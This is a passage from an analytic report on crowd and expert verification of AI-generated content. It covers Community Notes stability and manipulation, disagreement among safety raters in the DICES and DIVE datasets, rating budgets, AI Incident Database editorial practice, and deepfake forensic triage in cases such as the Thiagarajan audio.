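Some notes lose their status after X displays them. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024 and found that 30.2% later disappeared. Notes on health and politics were more likely to disappear, as were notes on posts by influential accounts. Notes on posts by left-leaning authors disappeared more often than those on posts by right-leaning authors.

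To see why, Chuai and colleagues used ratings of other notes to compare each rater's views with the note writer's. Once a note appeared, it drew many more ratings. Raters whose views were similar to the writer's increasingly rated it up, and those with opposing views rated it down. The first raters may have been more open-minded, or perhaps less interested in the subject, than those who came later. Some of the notes that disappeared were probably wrong, but accuracy alone doesn't keep a note on display because the score depends on what later raters think of it.

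The rule is also least useful where political division is greatest. If one side rejects every correction of its own politicians, an accurate note about them looks just like Note B. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that the writers disagreed about whether the post was misleading in 69% of cases where a post had several notes. Contributors also use notes to argue that a post needs no note.

A single viewpoint number causes a different problem when people divide along more than one line. Suppose left and right are equally split over a note about a language law, but speakers of the majority language like the note and speakers of the minority language don't. The viewpoint term can't represent the language divide, so the model treats it as random variation around an average. If most raters speak the majority language, the average is high and X may display the note as if opposing groups had agreed.

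Notes in small languages have a further disadvantage because they need raters who can read them. In the earlier table, a note that 75% of each side found helpful needed 24 ratings. If only 20 contributors who read Slovak see such a note, its score reaches only 0.38. The same note in English could easily pass. X opened the programme to contributors worldwide in 2024, but a small country may still have few active raters on one side of its own political divide. A network that works in several languages should report the share of items that receive a verdict in each language, or the English results will hide gaps in the others.

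Copies of a picture can also get different results, because the model scores notes, not pictures. Suppose contributors write separate notes on two posts with the same AI-made image. One note gets 24 ratings and appears, while an equally good one gets 20 and doesn't. A reader who sees both posts could conclude that the image in the second is real. Since 2023, X has let contributors write notes about an image itself, so that one note can cover matching posts, but software can miss cropped or altered copies. A network should group copies of an image and publish one answer on whether AI made it, while still judging each caption separately.

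### Who writes the notes, and who stops

A small group of people writes most notes. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that the top 1% of authors had written 28% of all notes by July 2025, and the top 10% had written 58%. Helpful notes are more concentrated among the few most prolific authors. According to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, 1% of authors have written 36% of helpful notes since 2024.

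Contributions within each month have been spread more evenly among note writers since late 2023. About 605,000 people rated at least one note in a month, while about 40,000 wrote at least one. The most active writers therefore have more influence over which posts get a proposed note than over which notes appear publicly. This matters for AI-made content if those writers follow politics closely but seldom look at, for example, fake footage of natural disasters.

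New authors are now less likely to stay. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. New authors have so far replaced those who left, but the programme already admits people from the whole world, so it can't keep growing by adding countries.

People may give up because nobody sees their notes, but the evidence for this is unclear. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared new authors whose first note scored just above the 0.40 threshold for publication with those whose note fell just below it. Luck largely decides which side of the line such notes land on, so a difference in how many authors continued would suggest that publication encourages people to stay. Across 134,525 first notes, the study found no clear effect. Laprevotte cites the same research as showing that authors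 whose first note succeeds are far more likely to write again, but people who write good first notes may simply be more committed. On the present evidence, a network shouldn't expect to keep its volunteers merely by publishing more of their notes.

### Coordinated rating

Groups can also organise to change a note's status. In one case described by Columbia Journalism Review, an accurate note on a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The account that had posted the story then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note down. About a day later, the note had returned to "Needs More Ratings". Reporters found at least twenty other such appeals from that channel and another. The timing suggests that the campaign worked, but notes often lose "helpful" status without one.

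In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published software on simulated ratings and found that a small minority of hostile raters could suppress helpful notes. X filters out raters whose judgements consistently differ from notes' final statuses. This removes some hostile accounts, but can also remove an honest person who is often right when the crowd is wrong.

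Making notes easier to publish also changes the risk of manipulation. In Laprevotte's tests, the precedent rule made it harder for coordinated accounts to suppress notes but easier for them to promote notes that didn't deserve it. A stricter version of the rule reduced undeserved promotion but lost much of the gain in speed and coverage. A network with fewer people than X can assign items to its checkers at random. It can also set aside ratings that arrive in a sudden burst until it has ratings from randomly chosen checkers to compare them with.

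### Whether agreement across groups means accuracy

The people who built Community Notes wanted readers with different views to trust it. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, they say they admired Wikipedia's speed and scale but saw challenges with trust and bias. Trust and accuracy are related, because people with opposing biases are unlikely to accept the same partisan falsehood. When both sides support a note, good evidence is often the best explanation. But they may also support it because it is politely written or repeats something most people wrongly believe.

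Notes can also be helpful without checking a fact. The title of Mantzarlis (2026), *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, indicates that some notes on Meta's platforms during the 2026 midterms were not fact-checks. A network that copies the rating "helpful" should therefore ask separately whether a note is accurate.

In the best-known test of accuracy, a 2024 study cited by Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, medical professionals assessed 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found 97% of them accurate. Vaccines are an easier subject than a new video because good public sources on them exist. The study also can't show how many accurate notes never appeared.

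A later study of health notes found more errors. In *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), a system built on language models classified 11.7% of notes with "helpful" status as irrelevant and 14.0% as incorrect. Two experts reviewed 89 notes classified as relevant but incorrect. They traced the errors to claims that the cited source didn't support, distorted or selective readings of a source, and conclusions that went too far. Since the percentages come from a model, some notes may have been misclassified. The two studies may also have applied different standards. A doctor can accept a note as medically true even if its link doesn't prove it, whereas the system compared claims with the cited evidence.

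Community Notes can also be compared with the work of professional fact-checkers. An early study cited by Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that contributors and fact-checkers agreed much more often than they disagreed. But the two aren't fully independent, and when a note repeats a fact-check, their agreement isn't evidence of the crowd's own judgement. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, found links to professional fact-checkers in at least 5% of English notes and 7% of helpful ones.

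None of these studies measured how often notes are right about whether AI made a picture. CONVEX can't be used to measure this because its labels come from the notes. An audit of notes that call an image or video AI-made could measure it, if the audit also included notes that never appeared.

Until someone does this, a network would be wise to use bridging mainly where political bias is the likely source of error, such as in judging whether a caption omits something important. When the question is whether an item is authentic, evidence of its origin should still count for more than agreement between the two sides.

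## Judging whether an AI output is harmful, where people differ for good reasons

Checkers can sometimes trace a picture to its origin, but an original file can't settle whether a joke is cruel or an image is demeaning. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a friend's birthday toast, and it includes a joke about the friend's accent. One checker skims the toast, misses the joke and calls the toast harmless. Another can't decide, because some friends would enjoy the joke and others wouldn't. A third, whose classmates mocked their accent for years, calls it harmful.

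The network should treat these checkers differently. The one who skimmed should read the toast again, and the undecided one needs to know more about the friend. The third understood the toast, so more training is unlikely to change their answer, and outvoting them would only hide the disagreement.

### Mistakes, ambiguous items and differences in values

A network can look for these three sources of disagreement by asking checkers to judge an item again, by reading their reasons, and by comparing groups.

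| Source of disagreement | Same checker some weeks later | Written reason | Pattern across checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless or mistaken checker | Often a different answer | Missing, or at odds with the item | One person dissents on all kinds of items |
| Ambiguous item | Sometimes a different answer | Names a missing fact or a second reading | People of every background split on the same item |
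| Different values or experience | Usually the same answer | Accepts the same facts but weighs them differently | People with similar experience dissent together on certain subjects |

Repeat judgements show how much disagreement guesswork and carelessness can explain. Suppose checkers who see an old item again reverse their own answer 10% of the time, at random. Two checkers with identical views would then also disagree on 10% of items. If different checkers actually disagree on 30%, the share of items on which their views really differ is

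(D − r) / (1 − 2r) = (0.30 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20) = 25%,

where D is the disagreement between checkers and r the rate at which they reverse themselves. That 25% still includes lasting mistakes, such as those of a checker who thinks "harmful" means "illegal". The estimate is also too high if people remember their first answer and repeat it, because r then looks too small.

Written reasons can expose a misunderstanding of that kind, as the experts' notes for NewsBench did when they revealed different standards of strictness. But many checkers write nothing, and some react first and look for a reason afterwards. A reader can't tell from a comment like "This is offensive" whether the checker's view was considered or hasty.

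Group patterns help distinguish real disagreement from random mistakes, which rarely line up with age, gender or ethnicity. But members of a group can make the same mistake. If checkers who learned English late miss a pun, their answers may look like a difference in values. The experience behind a disagreement may also be one that no form records, such as years of teasing over an accent.

### Whether each item has one correct label

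Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty made the best-known case against single labels in *Truth Is a Lie*, a 2015 article on seven "myths" of human annotation. These include the beliefs that each item has one true label, that disagreement is bad and that more detailed guidelines help. Aroyo and Welty argue that disagreement contains information about the item, the people judging it and the categories they have to use, and that a single label discards this information. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes two comments that both get the majority label "toxic", although raters are much more divided about one than the other.

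Better definitions helped experts sort chatbots' sources into types, but this doesn't contradict the point about guidelines. Source types are a convention, and people will usually accept whichever convention they are given. A guideline that declares jokes about accents harmless would also raise agreement, but it wouldn't change how anyone hears them.

Critics can reply that much disagreement is only noise. If every dissenting answer counted as a valid perspective, a network could never correct anyone. Safety researchers who value disagreement also discard some of it. Aroyo's team removed 19 of 123 raters from the DICES dataset for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. That filter could also remove someone who sincerely found all the conversations acceptable.

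Disagreement among checkers is a sign of error on some questions but not necessarily on others. A court case cited by a chatbot either exists or doesn't, so if checkers disagree about it, some of them are wrong. But whether a joke demeans people with an accent depends partly on how those people take it, so a divided vote may be the most accurate description available.

### How people judged provocative chatbot conversations

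In *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues measured how much people disagree about safety. Human testers tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers in conversations of up to five turns. Then 123 raters in the United States judged the chatbot's last answer in each of 350 conversations. They answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political statements and breaches of policy. After the team removed 19 raters, each conversation had 104 ratings, compared with the usual three to five. A separate set of 990 conversations had 60 to 70 ratings each, from people in India and the United States.

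Just over 60% of the ratings of the 350 conversations were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". Trust and safety experts had also labelled every conversation, and their label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of them. In 30% of conversations, the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4% it was the other way round.

Majority voting may explain some of that gap, since a conversation is still labeled "safe" when 45% of raters find it unsafe. The experts also write the rating guidelines, so they may have applied company policy where the crowd used its own sense of harm. The comparison therefore can't show which group was more accurate.

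The scoring rule probably caused some of the crowd's disagreement, because a "yes" to any of the 16 questions made the whole conversation "unsafe". If a rater clicked "yes" by mistake on 1% of questions, about 15% of conversations that the rater considered safe would count as unsafe (1 − 0.99¹⁶).

Most of the group results describe how much members of a group agreed with one another. Latine raters had the highest agreement after correction for chance. On two measures of how concentrated the votes were, White raters scored highest and multiracial raters lowest. The rankings probably differ because those two measures don't correct for chance. Each group had only 13 to 25 people. High agreement within a group also doesn't show which conversations that group judged differently from the others.

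### How people judged AI-made images

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) compared groups more directly with a dataset called DIVE, which pairs each of 1,000 prompts with an image that a model generated from it. The researchers recruited 23 to 25 people for each of 30 groups, one for every combination of two genders, three age ranges and five ethnicities. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they had 637 raters, who had each judged about 50 pairs. Raters used five-point scales to score how harmful they found each pair and how harmful they thought others would find it.

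Chance-corrected agreement was only 0.24. That is partly by design, because the team had favoured pairs on which earlier raters were divided.

The average differences between groups were real but small. When a woman and a man rated a pair for harm to themselves, the probability that the woman gave the higher score was 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 between Black and White raters and 0.503 between the youngest and oldest age groups. For harm to others, the probability fell to 0.52 for the gender comparison and 0.53 for the comparison of Black and White raters. Someone's group is therefore a weak predictor of how that person will rate a particular image.

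Grouping raters by a combination of characteristics, such as race and age, revealed somewhat more than grouping them by one. Rastogi and colleagues divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with everyone else. The ratio was 1.12 for Black raters as a whole and 1.39 for Black raters aged 18 to 27, the highest of any group. Most other groups had ratios close to 1.

To see whether such differences would change verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from all other raters. Of the 450 pairs about bias, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 that the other raters would probably have passed. The researchers counted a pair only if this happened in at least half of 100 draws. But each pair had only about 32 ratings, roughly six from each ethnic group, so the draws reused the same few people's ratings, and some of the pairs may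 have been counted by chance.

Rastogi and colleagues also found that raters trained in safety policy often passed images about bias that the diverse raters considered harmful. However, the way they selected the images exaggerates this difference. Each image came from a contest in which its submitter called it unsafe and five policy raters then judged it. The team gave first priority to images with three "unsafe" votes out of six, one from the submitter and two from policy raters, so most of the policy raters had already passed these images before the comparison began. Two automated classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, also missed many of the bias images. Because they played no part in the selection, their misses are better evidence that this kind of harm is overlooked.

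### Reasons that didn't fit the form

The DIVE raters could also write comments, and *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analysed all 5,372 of them. The form offered only bias, sexually explicit content and violence as types of harm, but many comments were about something else. Raters mentioned fear 233 times and sadness 62 times, and 168 comments expressed confusion. Some raters found a distorted face disturbing, and one took the distortion as a sign of pain, although developers of image models usually treat it as a technical fault.

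Raters also disagreed about what they were judging. The instructions told them to concentrate on the image, but some objected to the prompt. One wrote that the image wasn't harmful "but the prompt definitely is". Two raters could agree about both the prompt and the image and still give opposite scores. A form with separate questions for the prompt and the image would remove that disagreement.

Raters scored harm to themselves and harm to others separately, on a scale from 0 to 4. White raters averaged 0.70 for themselves and 1.04 for others, and Black raters averaged 1.09 and 1.23. Men averaged 0.77 and 1.13, and women 0.98 and 1.21. The groups differed less when judging harm to others, perhaps because everyone was imagining a similar public. Checkers who are asked only whether something is "harmful" have to choose for themselves whose harm to consider.

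When Wang and colleagues removed 350 sexual and gender-related pairs, the gap between women's and men's ratings hardly changed. It should have narrowed if women's scores were higher because many of the images sexualised women. When the researchers removed 200 pairs about race and nationality, the gap between White and non-White raters also hardly changed.

The comments are better evidence of what kinds of reasoning raters used than of how common each kind was. Raters commented on only 16.8% of the pairs they saw, and a third of raters never commented. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o identify moral themes in the comments and found that comments about care and purity were associated with more disagreement. That result is weak because, when they tested the model on posts that people had already labelled, it found only 42% of those about care and 20% of those about purity.

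### One item, four ways to report it

Wang and colleagues describe a prompt-image pair whose prompt contained the n-word. Every Black rater judged the image safe, and every other rater judged it unsafe. Two hypothetical images can illustrate the effect of different reporting rules. The first has this same split among 30 ratings, six of them from Black raters. The second has the same total vote, but the dissent is spread across groups.

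| Way of reporting | Image with the n-word in its prompt | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| "Unsafe" if at least 30% say so | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| "Unsafe" only if at least 90% say so | Safe | Safe |
| Full distribution | 80% unsafe, 20% safe | 80% unsafe, 20% safe |
| By group | Black raters 0% unsafe, others 100% | Black raters 83% unsafe, others 79% |

Only the group figures distinguish the two images. A majority vote hides the dissent, and the full distribution shows its size but not who dissented. Bridging would probably leave the first image without a verdict if raters' viewpoints split along the same lines.

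In this case, a low threshold would overrule the people the slur targets, even though people often propose low thresholds to protect minorities by letting a small group's objection count. A network that wants to give the targeted people more say has to name them in its rule and defend that choice.

The group figures are also uncertain. With only six Black raters, the true share of Black Americans who would call the image unsafe could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to about 40%. The split is unlikely to be an accident, because if six dissenters were scattered at random among the 30 raters, all six would be Black on only about one item in 600,000. Weaker patterns are much less convincing, because chance alone would make at least four of the six dissenters Black on about seven in every 1,000 such items. Someone searching a large dataset should therefore expect to find a few.

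Even the perfect split doesn't prove that the raters' values differ, because some may have reacted to the slur in the prompt and others to the image alone. The network could test this by asking raters about the prompt and the image separately, and asking several people on each side for their reasons.

Publishing results by group reduces the checkers' privacy, because they must reveal personal details. When all six members of a group agree on an item, the published figure also reveals how each of them voted. Results for a small group should therefore combine many items.

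### How many raters a stable result needs

The number of raters needed depends on the purpose of the ratings. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) distinguishes between recovering one true label and matching the distribution of people's answers. For one true label, the paper cites work showing that, under certain assumptions, a large budget can be better spent on labeling new items than on relabeling the same ones. Matching a distribution takes many answers to the same item. If people are evenly divided, the margin of error on the share who call an item harmful is about 44 percentage points with 5 raters, 31 with 10, 15 with 40 and 10 with 100.

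Researchers from Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology have tested this trade-off in several studies. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) found that for every dataset they tried, 1,000 ratings or fewer could be enough under at least one way of scoring, and that the smallest sufficient budget nearly always had more than ten raters per item. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) concluded that even the few datasets with several ratings per item don't have enough.

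A third study from the group shows that these estimates can be too low, because they treat every rating as if it came from a new person. In reality, a strict rater is strict on many items. When the same K raters judge all N items, the variance of the overall share of "harmful" votes is

σ²(items)/N + σ²(raters)/K + σ²(rest)/(NK).

The first two variances describe how much items and raters differ, and the third is the remaining variation. Adding items doesn't reduce the rater term. If raters' personal rates of saying "harmful" vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, five raters leave a margin of error of at least 13 points, however many items they judge. Forty raters reduce that to about 5 points and a hundred to 3. A network can also spread its items over several hundred volunteers. This makes the overall share judged harmful much steadier, but the result for each item still depends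 on a few people.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured this effect by resampling real ratings. They drew one set of human ratings as the standard and two more to represent the answers of two AI models. They then replaced 30% of one model's answers with random ones and looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to reliably identify the worse model. "Followed" in the table means the simulation kept each rater's habits across items.

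| Ratings | Comparing majority labels | Comparing full distributions |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, raters not followed | 5,000 (40 per item) | 1,000 (40 per item) |
| DICES, raters followed | 5,000 (40 per item) | 1,000 (100 per item) |
| Social media comments, raters not followed | 500 (1 per item) | 500 (9 per item) |
| Social media comments, raters followed | 2,500 (1 per item) | 1,000 (20 per item) |

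Tracking individual raters increased the number of ratings needed for the social media comments from 500 to 2,500 when the researchers compared majority labels. For DICES, the total stayed the same, but the evidence was weaker and comparing full distributions required more raters per item. A smaller difference between the models was much harder to detect. When only 20% of the worse model's answers were random, 2,500 ratings were enough to identify it on DICES using full distributions, but even 50,000 weren't enough using majority labels.

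The low totals can mislead, because 1,000 ratings at 100 per item cover only ten items. Ten conversations may be enough to detect random errors, which affect every kind of item equally, but not to tell whether a model handles medical advice well and fails on racial stereotypes. Real models' errors usually follow some such pattern, so Korn and Welty's advice to use more than ten raters and about 1,000 ratings is best read as a minimum for one kind of item. They also recommend putting ratings toward more items if only the majority label matters.

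Weighting raters may seem like a cheaper solution. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) estimates each rater's error table much as the Dawid–Skene method does, but keeps the probability of each label instead of choosing one. An AI answer with a 70% chance of being correct and a 20% chance of being partly correct earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.8 points. A system's score is the average over all its answers.

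In simulations with five to nine labels per item, these scores were closer to the truth than majority voting, though less close than ordinary Dawid–Skene. With three labels, they were worse than majority voting. On real ratings of six chatbots, where two raters agreed only 53% of the time, leaving out some raters changed the chatbots' ranks less under this method than under majority voting (an average standard deviation of 0.20 places, compared with 0.26). With all the raters included, every method ranked the chatbots in the same order. On two datasets with higher agreement, the method made no difference to stability, and on 39 medical summaries with two raters each, its results were slightly less stable.

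STABLEVAL also assumes that each item has one true quality level, so its probabilities don't represent differences in values. Suppose an answer is equally likely to be harmful or harmless beforehand, and 30 raters, each right 80% of the time, vote 24 to 6 that it is harmful. The method would multiply the odds of "harmful" by 4 for each of the 18 votes in the margin, which gives about 70 billion to one. That result doesn't show that a fifth of the raters disagreed, and if the same people often dissent together, the method will treat them as inaccurate. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that such models could "obscure genuine minority perspectives".

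### Using crowd verdicts to train and test AI models

Developers who use crowd verdicts need to know which can serve as single labels.

| Question about an AI output | What to keep | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source it cites exist and support the claim? | Single label | Another checker can open the source |
| Is the medical dose it recommends dangerous? | Single label, once a specialist confirms it | Ordinary raters may share a mistake |
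| Does it reveal a private person's home address? | Single label, with the version of the rule | A written rule has already settled what counts |
| Does the image demean a group of people? | Distribution, with results by group over many images | The answer depends on how people take it |
| Is the image disturbing? | Distribution, separately for self and others | Both answers can be true for different people |

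A model can learn from a distribution almost as easily as from a single label. Suppose a safety classifier gives a probability p that an answer is harmful, and a share q of raters said that it was. A common training penalty is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

which is lowest when p equals q. If 55% of raters find a joke harmful, the penalty pushes the classifier towards 55%. A majority label sets q to 1 and pushes it towards certainty, as it would for an answer that every rater condemned. Bonagiri and colleagues cite a large study in which distributions from crowds gave models better estimates of their own uncertainty than majority labels did.

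The same applies to testing. Classifiers that give the joke 56% and 99% are equally correct when scored against a majority label, but scoring them against the raters' 55% shows that the first is off by 1 point and the second by 44. This test still needs enough raters, since five are too few to distinguish 55% from 80%.

A chatbot has to answer or refuse, so somebody must decide how much objection is too much. Votes can't settle this, because the same level of objection can matter more for some requests than others. If 30% of checkers object, that could justify refusing to write a joke about a stranger but be a poor reason to refuse a question about a contested war. Legislators decide some cases by making certain content illegal. The developer is responsible for its product, so it should decide the rest and publish its thresholds and the name of whoever approved them. A verification network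 should publish the same information for its own labels, and ask people from the most affected groups to help write the rules before checkers apply them.

Storing how raters voted on each item makes it easier to revise the threshold for labeling an output harmful. If a developer lowers the threshold from 50% of raters to 30%, it can relabel every old item from the stored votes. If it had kept only the majority labels, it would have to pay for all the ratings again.

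### How the AI Incident Database decides

Some verdicts have to be yes or no because they decide whether an item enters a collection. Editors of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, make this decision about events that people report. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes how they did so for more than 750 incidents, drawing on over 3,000 reports.

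An incident is an alleged event in which an AI system is implicated in harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. Uber's self-driving cars running red lights counted as a near harm. A danger that hasn't yet led to a known event is an "issue", which the OECD calls a "hazard". The editors added this category after reports that didn't qualify as incidents had accumulated for two years, according to *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022).

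The editorial guide of the AI Incident Database turns the definition into a short check. There must be a specific event, the harm must exceed "ordinary friction", and it must be true that the harm would not have happened without the AI (a but-for test). Suppose a newspaper reports that a man fell ill after following a chatbot's diet advice. The editor asks whether he would have eaten the same things anyway, and gives the entry a cautious title, such as "Man reportedly fell ill after following chatbot's diet". If he sues a month later, the editor should add the lawsuit to the existing entry, because it isn't a new event.

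Some events don't fit this scheme. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm helped accuse thousands of families of fraud, and editors could count this as one incident or as one per family. The harm also had no clear start or end. YouTube's recommendations allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any individual viewer suffered harm, but the editors included the case because of the possible damage to society.

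Paeth and colleagues add that nobody can fully prove a but-for claim, because it concerns something that didn't happen. They report that the database's core method did not explicitly address uncertainty. Under the current guide, editors are supposed to write a brief note about any doubt that a colleague couldn't reconstruct from the sources. In a separate classification of technical failures, which covered 188 incidents in 2024, annotators mark each entry as "known" or "potential" and store the passage from the report and their reasoning beside it. For the man with the diet, "he asked a chatbot" could be marked "known" from his messages, while "the chatbot invented the advice" would remain "potential" until someone found a source for the advice or ruled one out.

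Another classification separates visible harms, such as injuries, from less tangible ones. Annotators using it still differed after several rounds of work on the definitions, which Paeth and colleagues attribute partly to the annotators' cultural and personal experiences. A network that records incidents can therefore decide whether to include an event without agreeing on its severity, and publish the annotators' separate ratings beside the entry.

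## Passing hard cases to specialists and publishing the result

Some items remain unresolved after checkers have searched for the source and voted, and forensic specialists can examine only a few of them. The workload is growing. According to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of what the British charity checks. At the Indian fact-checking outlet BOOM, it rose from 8.35% of debunked items in 2024 to 20.5% in 2025. BOOM's AI-related checks roughly doubled, from 108 to 219, which implies that its total output fell from about 1,290 checks to 1,070.

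### Choosing which items to pass on

A triage rule can use four things: possible harm, spread, disagreement among checkers and missing provenance. Harm and spread indicate how much a wrong verdict would cost, while disagreement and missing provenance indicate how likely one is. Expected loss is cost times probability, so a simple score multiplies the two:

priority = harm × spread × (disagreement + missing provenance).

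| Points | Harm from a wrong verdict | Spread | Disagreement | Missing provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | – | Checkers agree | Source known |
| 1 | Minor | Few people | A minority dissents | Some trace of a source |
| 2 | Serious for one person | Growing | Nearly even split | No trace |
| 3 | Serious for many people | Fast | – | – |

For the harm column, a network could use the eight kinds of harm in Full Fact's study with the University of Westminster, which range from social unrest to online scams. Most items in that study had little potential for harm, so they would rarely need a specialist.

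In November 2026 the fact-checking site Lead Stories examined a video of a crowd in Gosport, England, chanting "Deport" at an anti-immigration protest. Real protests had taken place there, and a fake could add to the tension, so harm scores 3. Suppose spread scores 2. The video's own caption disclosed that it was AI-generated, so if checkers also agree, both measures of doubt score 0, and so does the priority. Volunteers can publish this verdict without a specialist's help.

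*An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (Rest of World, 2023) describes the second item, a 26-second recording from April 2023. In it, Palanivel Thiagarajan, then finance minister of the state of Tamil Nadu, seems to accuse members of his own party of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. A political opponent released it, and nobody claimed to be its source. If it was spreading fast and seven checkers split 4–3, it would score 3 × 3 × (2 + 2) = 36, the maximum.

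Adding the points instead would give the Gosport video 5. It would also give 5 to an untraceable picture of a giant pumpkin that few people have seen and checkers disagree about. Multiplying gives both 0, which is right because the video is already resolved and the picture doesn't matter.

An item of unknown origin keeps a score above zero even when all the checkers agree, because they may all be making the same mistake. Checkers should score both the harm of a false alarm and the harm of a missed fake, and use the higher figure. WITNESS (2026) told the Oversight Board that about a third of the cases its specialists receive are authentic media that people have falsely called AI-generated.

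The specialists' capacity can set the cut-off. If they can take five cases a week, they should get the four with the highest scores and one chosen at random from the rest. Without the random case, the network would never learn what its rule overlooks. The measure of spread should reflect how fast an item is spreading, because a verdict can't help people who have already seen the item and moved on. It should also be relative to the size of the language's audience, or Slovak items will always rank below English ones.

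### From request to answer

WITNESS launched its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in March 2023 (anlen and Wojciak, *TRIED*, 2025). Journalists, fact-checkers and human-rights groups submit cases, and WITNESS passes the files to forensic teams at universities and companies. In the pilot, about 40 experts analysed dozens of clips and investigated six cases in depth, four of which were audio fakes, according to GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*. The number of experts on a case varies, partly because some decline files that are too poor in quality.

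WITNESS then explains the findings to the fact-checker in plain language, including anything that made the analysis less reliable and any conflict between tools. In a case from Georgia, a detector flagged a video submitted as evidence against protesters, but experts found that the supposed manipulation was ordinary editing, with blurred sections and a red circle to mark a key area (Wojciak and anlen, 2025, *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*). When none of the experts knew the language of a recording, however, they had to rely on the detectors alone.

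Both accounts describe inconclusive cases, but neither gives an overall rate. Low-quality recordings from Nigeria, Uganda and Venezuela produced no firm result. Experts also struggle when a file is a copy of a copy, such as a clip of an alleged strike on Tehran that someone filmed from a monitor showing security-camera footage. A published rate would need to include the files that experts declined, or the service would seem to reach firm answers more often than it does.

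It is particularly hard to prove that a recording is authentic. During Ghana's elections, a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a real video of his own speech as a deepfake. The force's experts confirmed that the video was real but struggled to prove it, because the absence of AI traces is only weak evidence of authenticity.

Anyone can forward an audio or video file to the WhatsApp number of India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit. Raina (2024), the unit's head, describes the process in *Year of elections*. Staff review the file and, if they suspect AI, run it through several detectors. If at least three indicate AI, the unit asks its forensic partners for an analysis. It then publishes a report and sends it to the person who asked. In 2024 the unit had seven detection and forensic partners, according to TimesTech's *MCA’s WhatsApp tipline has emerged as trusted resource to combat AI-generated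 misinformation*. Raina doesn't report how often the answer is inconclusive.

The three-detector rule saves experts' time, but it may keep the hardest fakes from reaching them. Suppose the unit runs five detectors that make independent errors. If each catches 60% of fakes, at least three will flag about 68% of them. If each catches only 30%, as might happen with noisy phone recordings, the share falls to 16%. This matters in India, where fact-checkers found fake audio more urgent than fake video, according to talks with Raina reported in *Audio Spoof Detection for Indian setting* (Singh, 2025). A network that copies the rule should also send experts high-harm items that detectors disagree on.

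One of the unit's early cases involved a 57-second recording of a woman shouting insults. Social media users claimed it was Nara Bhuvaneswari, the wife of an Indian party leader, insulting Dalits, whom the caste system has long oppressed. Her husband's party called it a deepfake. NewsMeter's *Bhuvaneswari's Audio* (2024) reports that the unit sent the recording to two partners, Hany Farid's forensic laboratory at Berkeley and the start-up ContrailsAI. Farid's lab found nothing odd in the accent or intonation and noted that AI did not convincingly imitate anger. ContrailsAI cloned the voices of several Telugu politicians for comparison and found that the clones lacked the recording's voice quality and intonation.

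Both ruled out AI, but neither could confirm that the speaker was Bhuvaneswari. The woman also never mentioned Dalits, which anyone who understood Telugu could have confirmed without a lab's help. The point about anger is evidence only about voice generators from early 2024.

anlen and Wojciak's TRIED benchmark offers a checklist for choosing detectors under six headings: performance on real-world files, clear explanations, accessibility, fairness across languages and groups, regular updates, and fit with other ways of verifying content. It helps a network ask the right questions, but it doesn't measure which detector is most accurate. In one of its examples, a detector correctly flagged an AI-generated image, then called it authentic after someone cropped it or reduced its resolution. A network can easily test for this by cropping its own known-answer images or reducing their resolution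 before relying on a detector.

### Where the experts differed on Thiagarajan

K. Annamalai, the Tamil Nadu leader of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), released the recording of Thiagarajan, who called it "machine-generated". On 25 April Annamalai released a second, much clearer 56-second recording, in which Thiagarajan seems to criticise his own party and praise the BJP. Thiagarajan blamed a "blackmail gang". Rest of World sent both recordings to WITNESS's force, which arranged three independent analyses.

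| Team | Method | 26-second recording | 56-second recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMedia | Human evaluation, then its own detector | Inconclusive because of noise | Authentic, with 87% confidence |
| University of Naples Federico II | Comparison with 50 minutes of his public speeches | Close to his voice at first, then less so, possibly because of noise | Authentic throughout |
| Reality Defender | Detectors and human experts | "Very likely fake" | Likely authentic |

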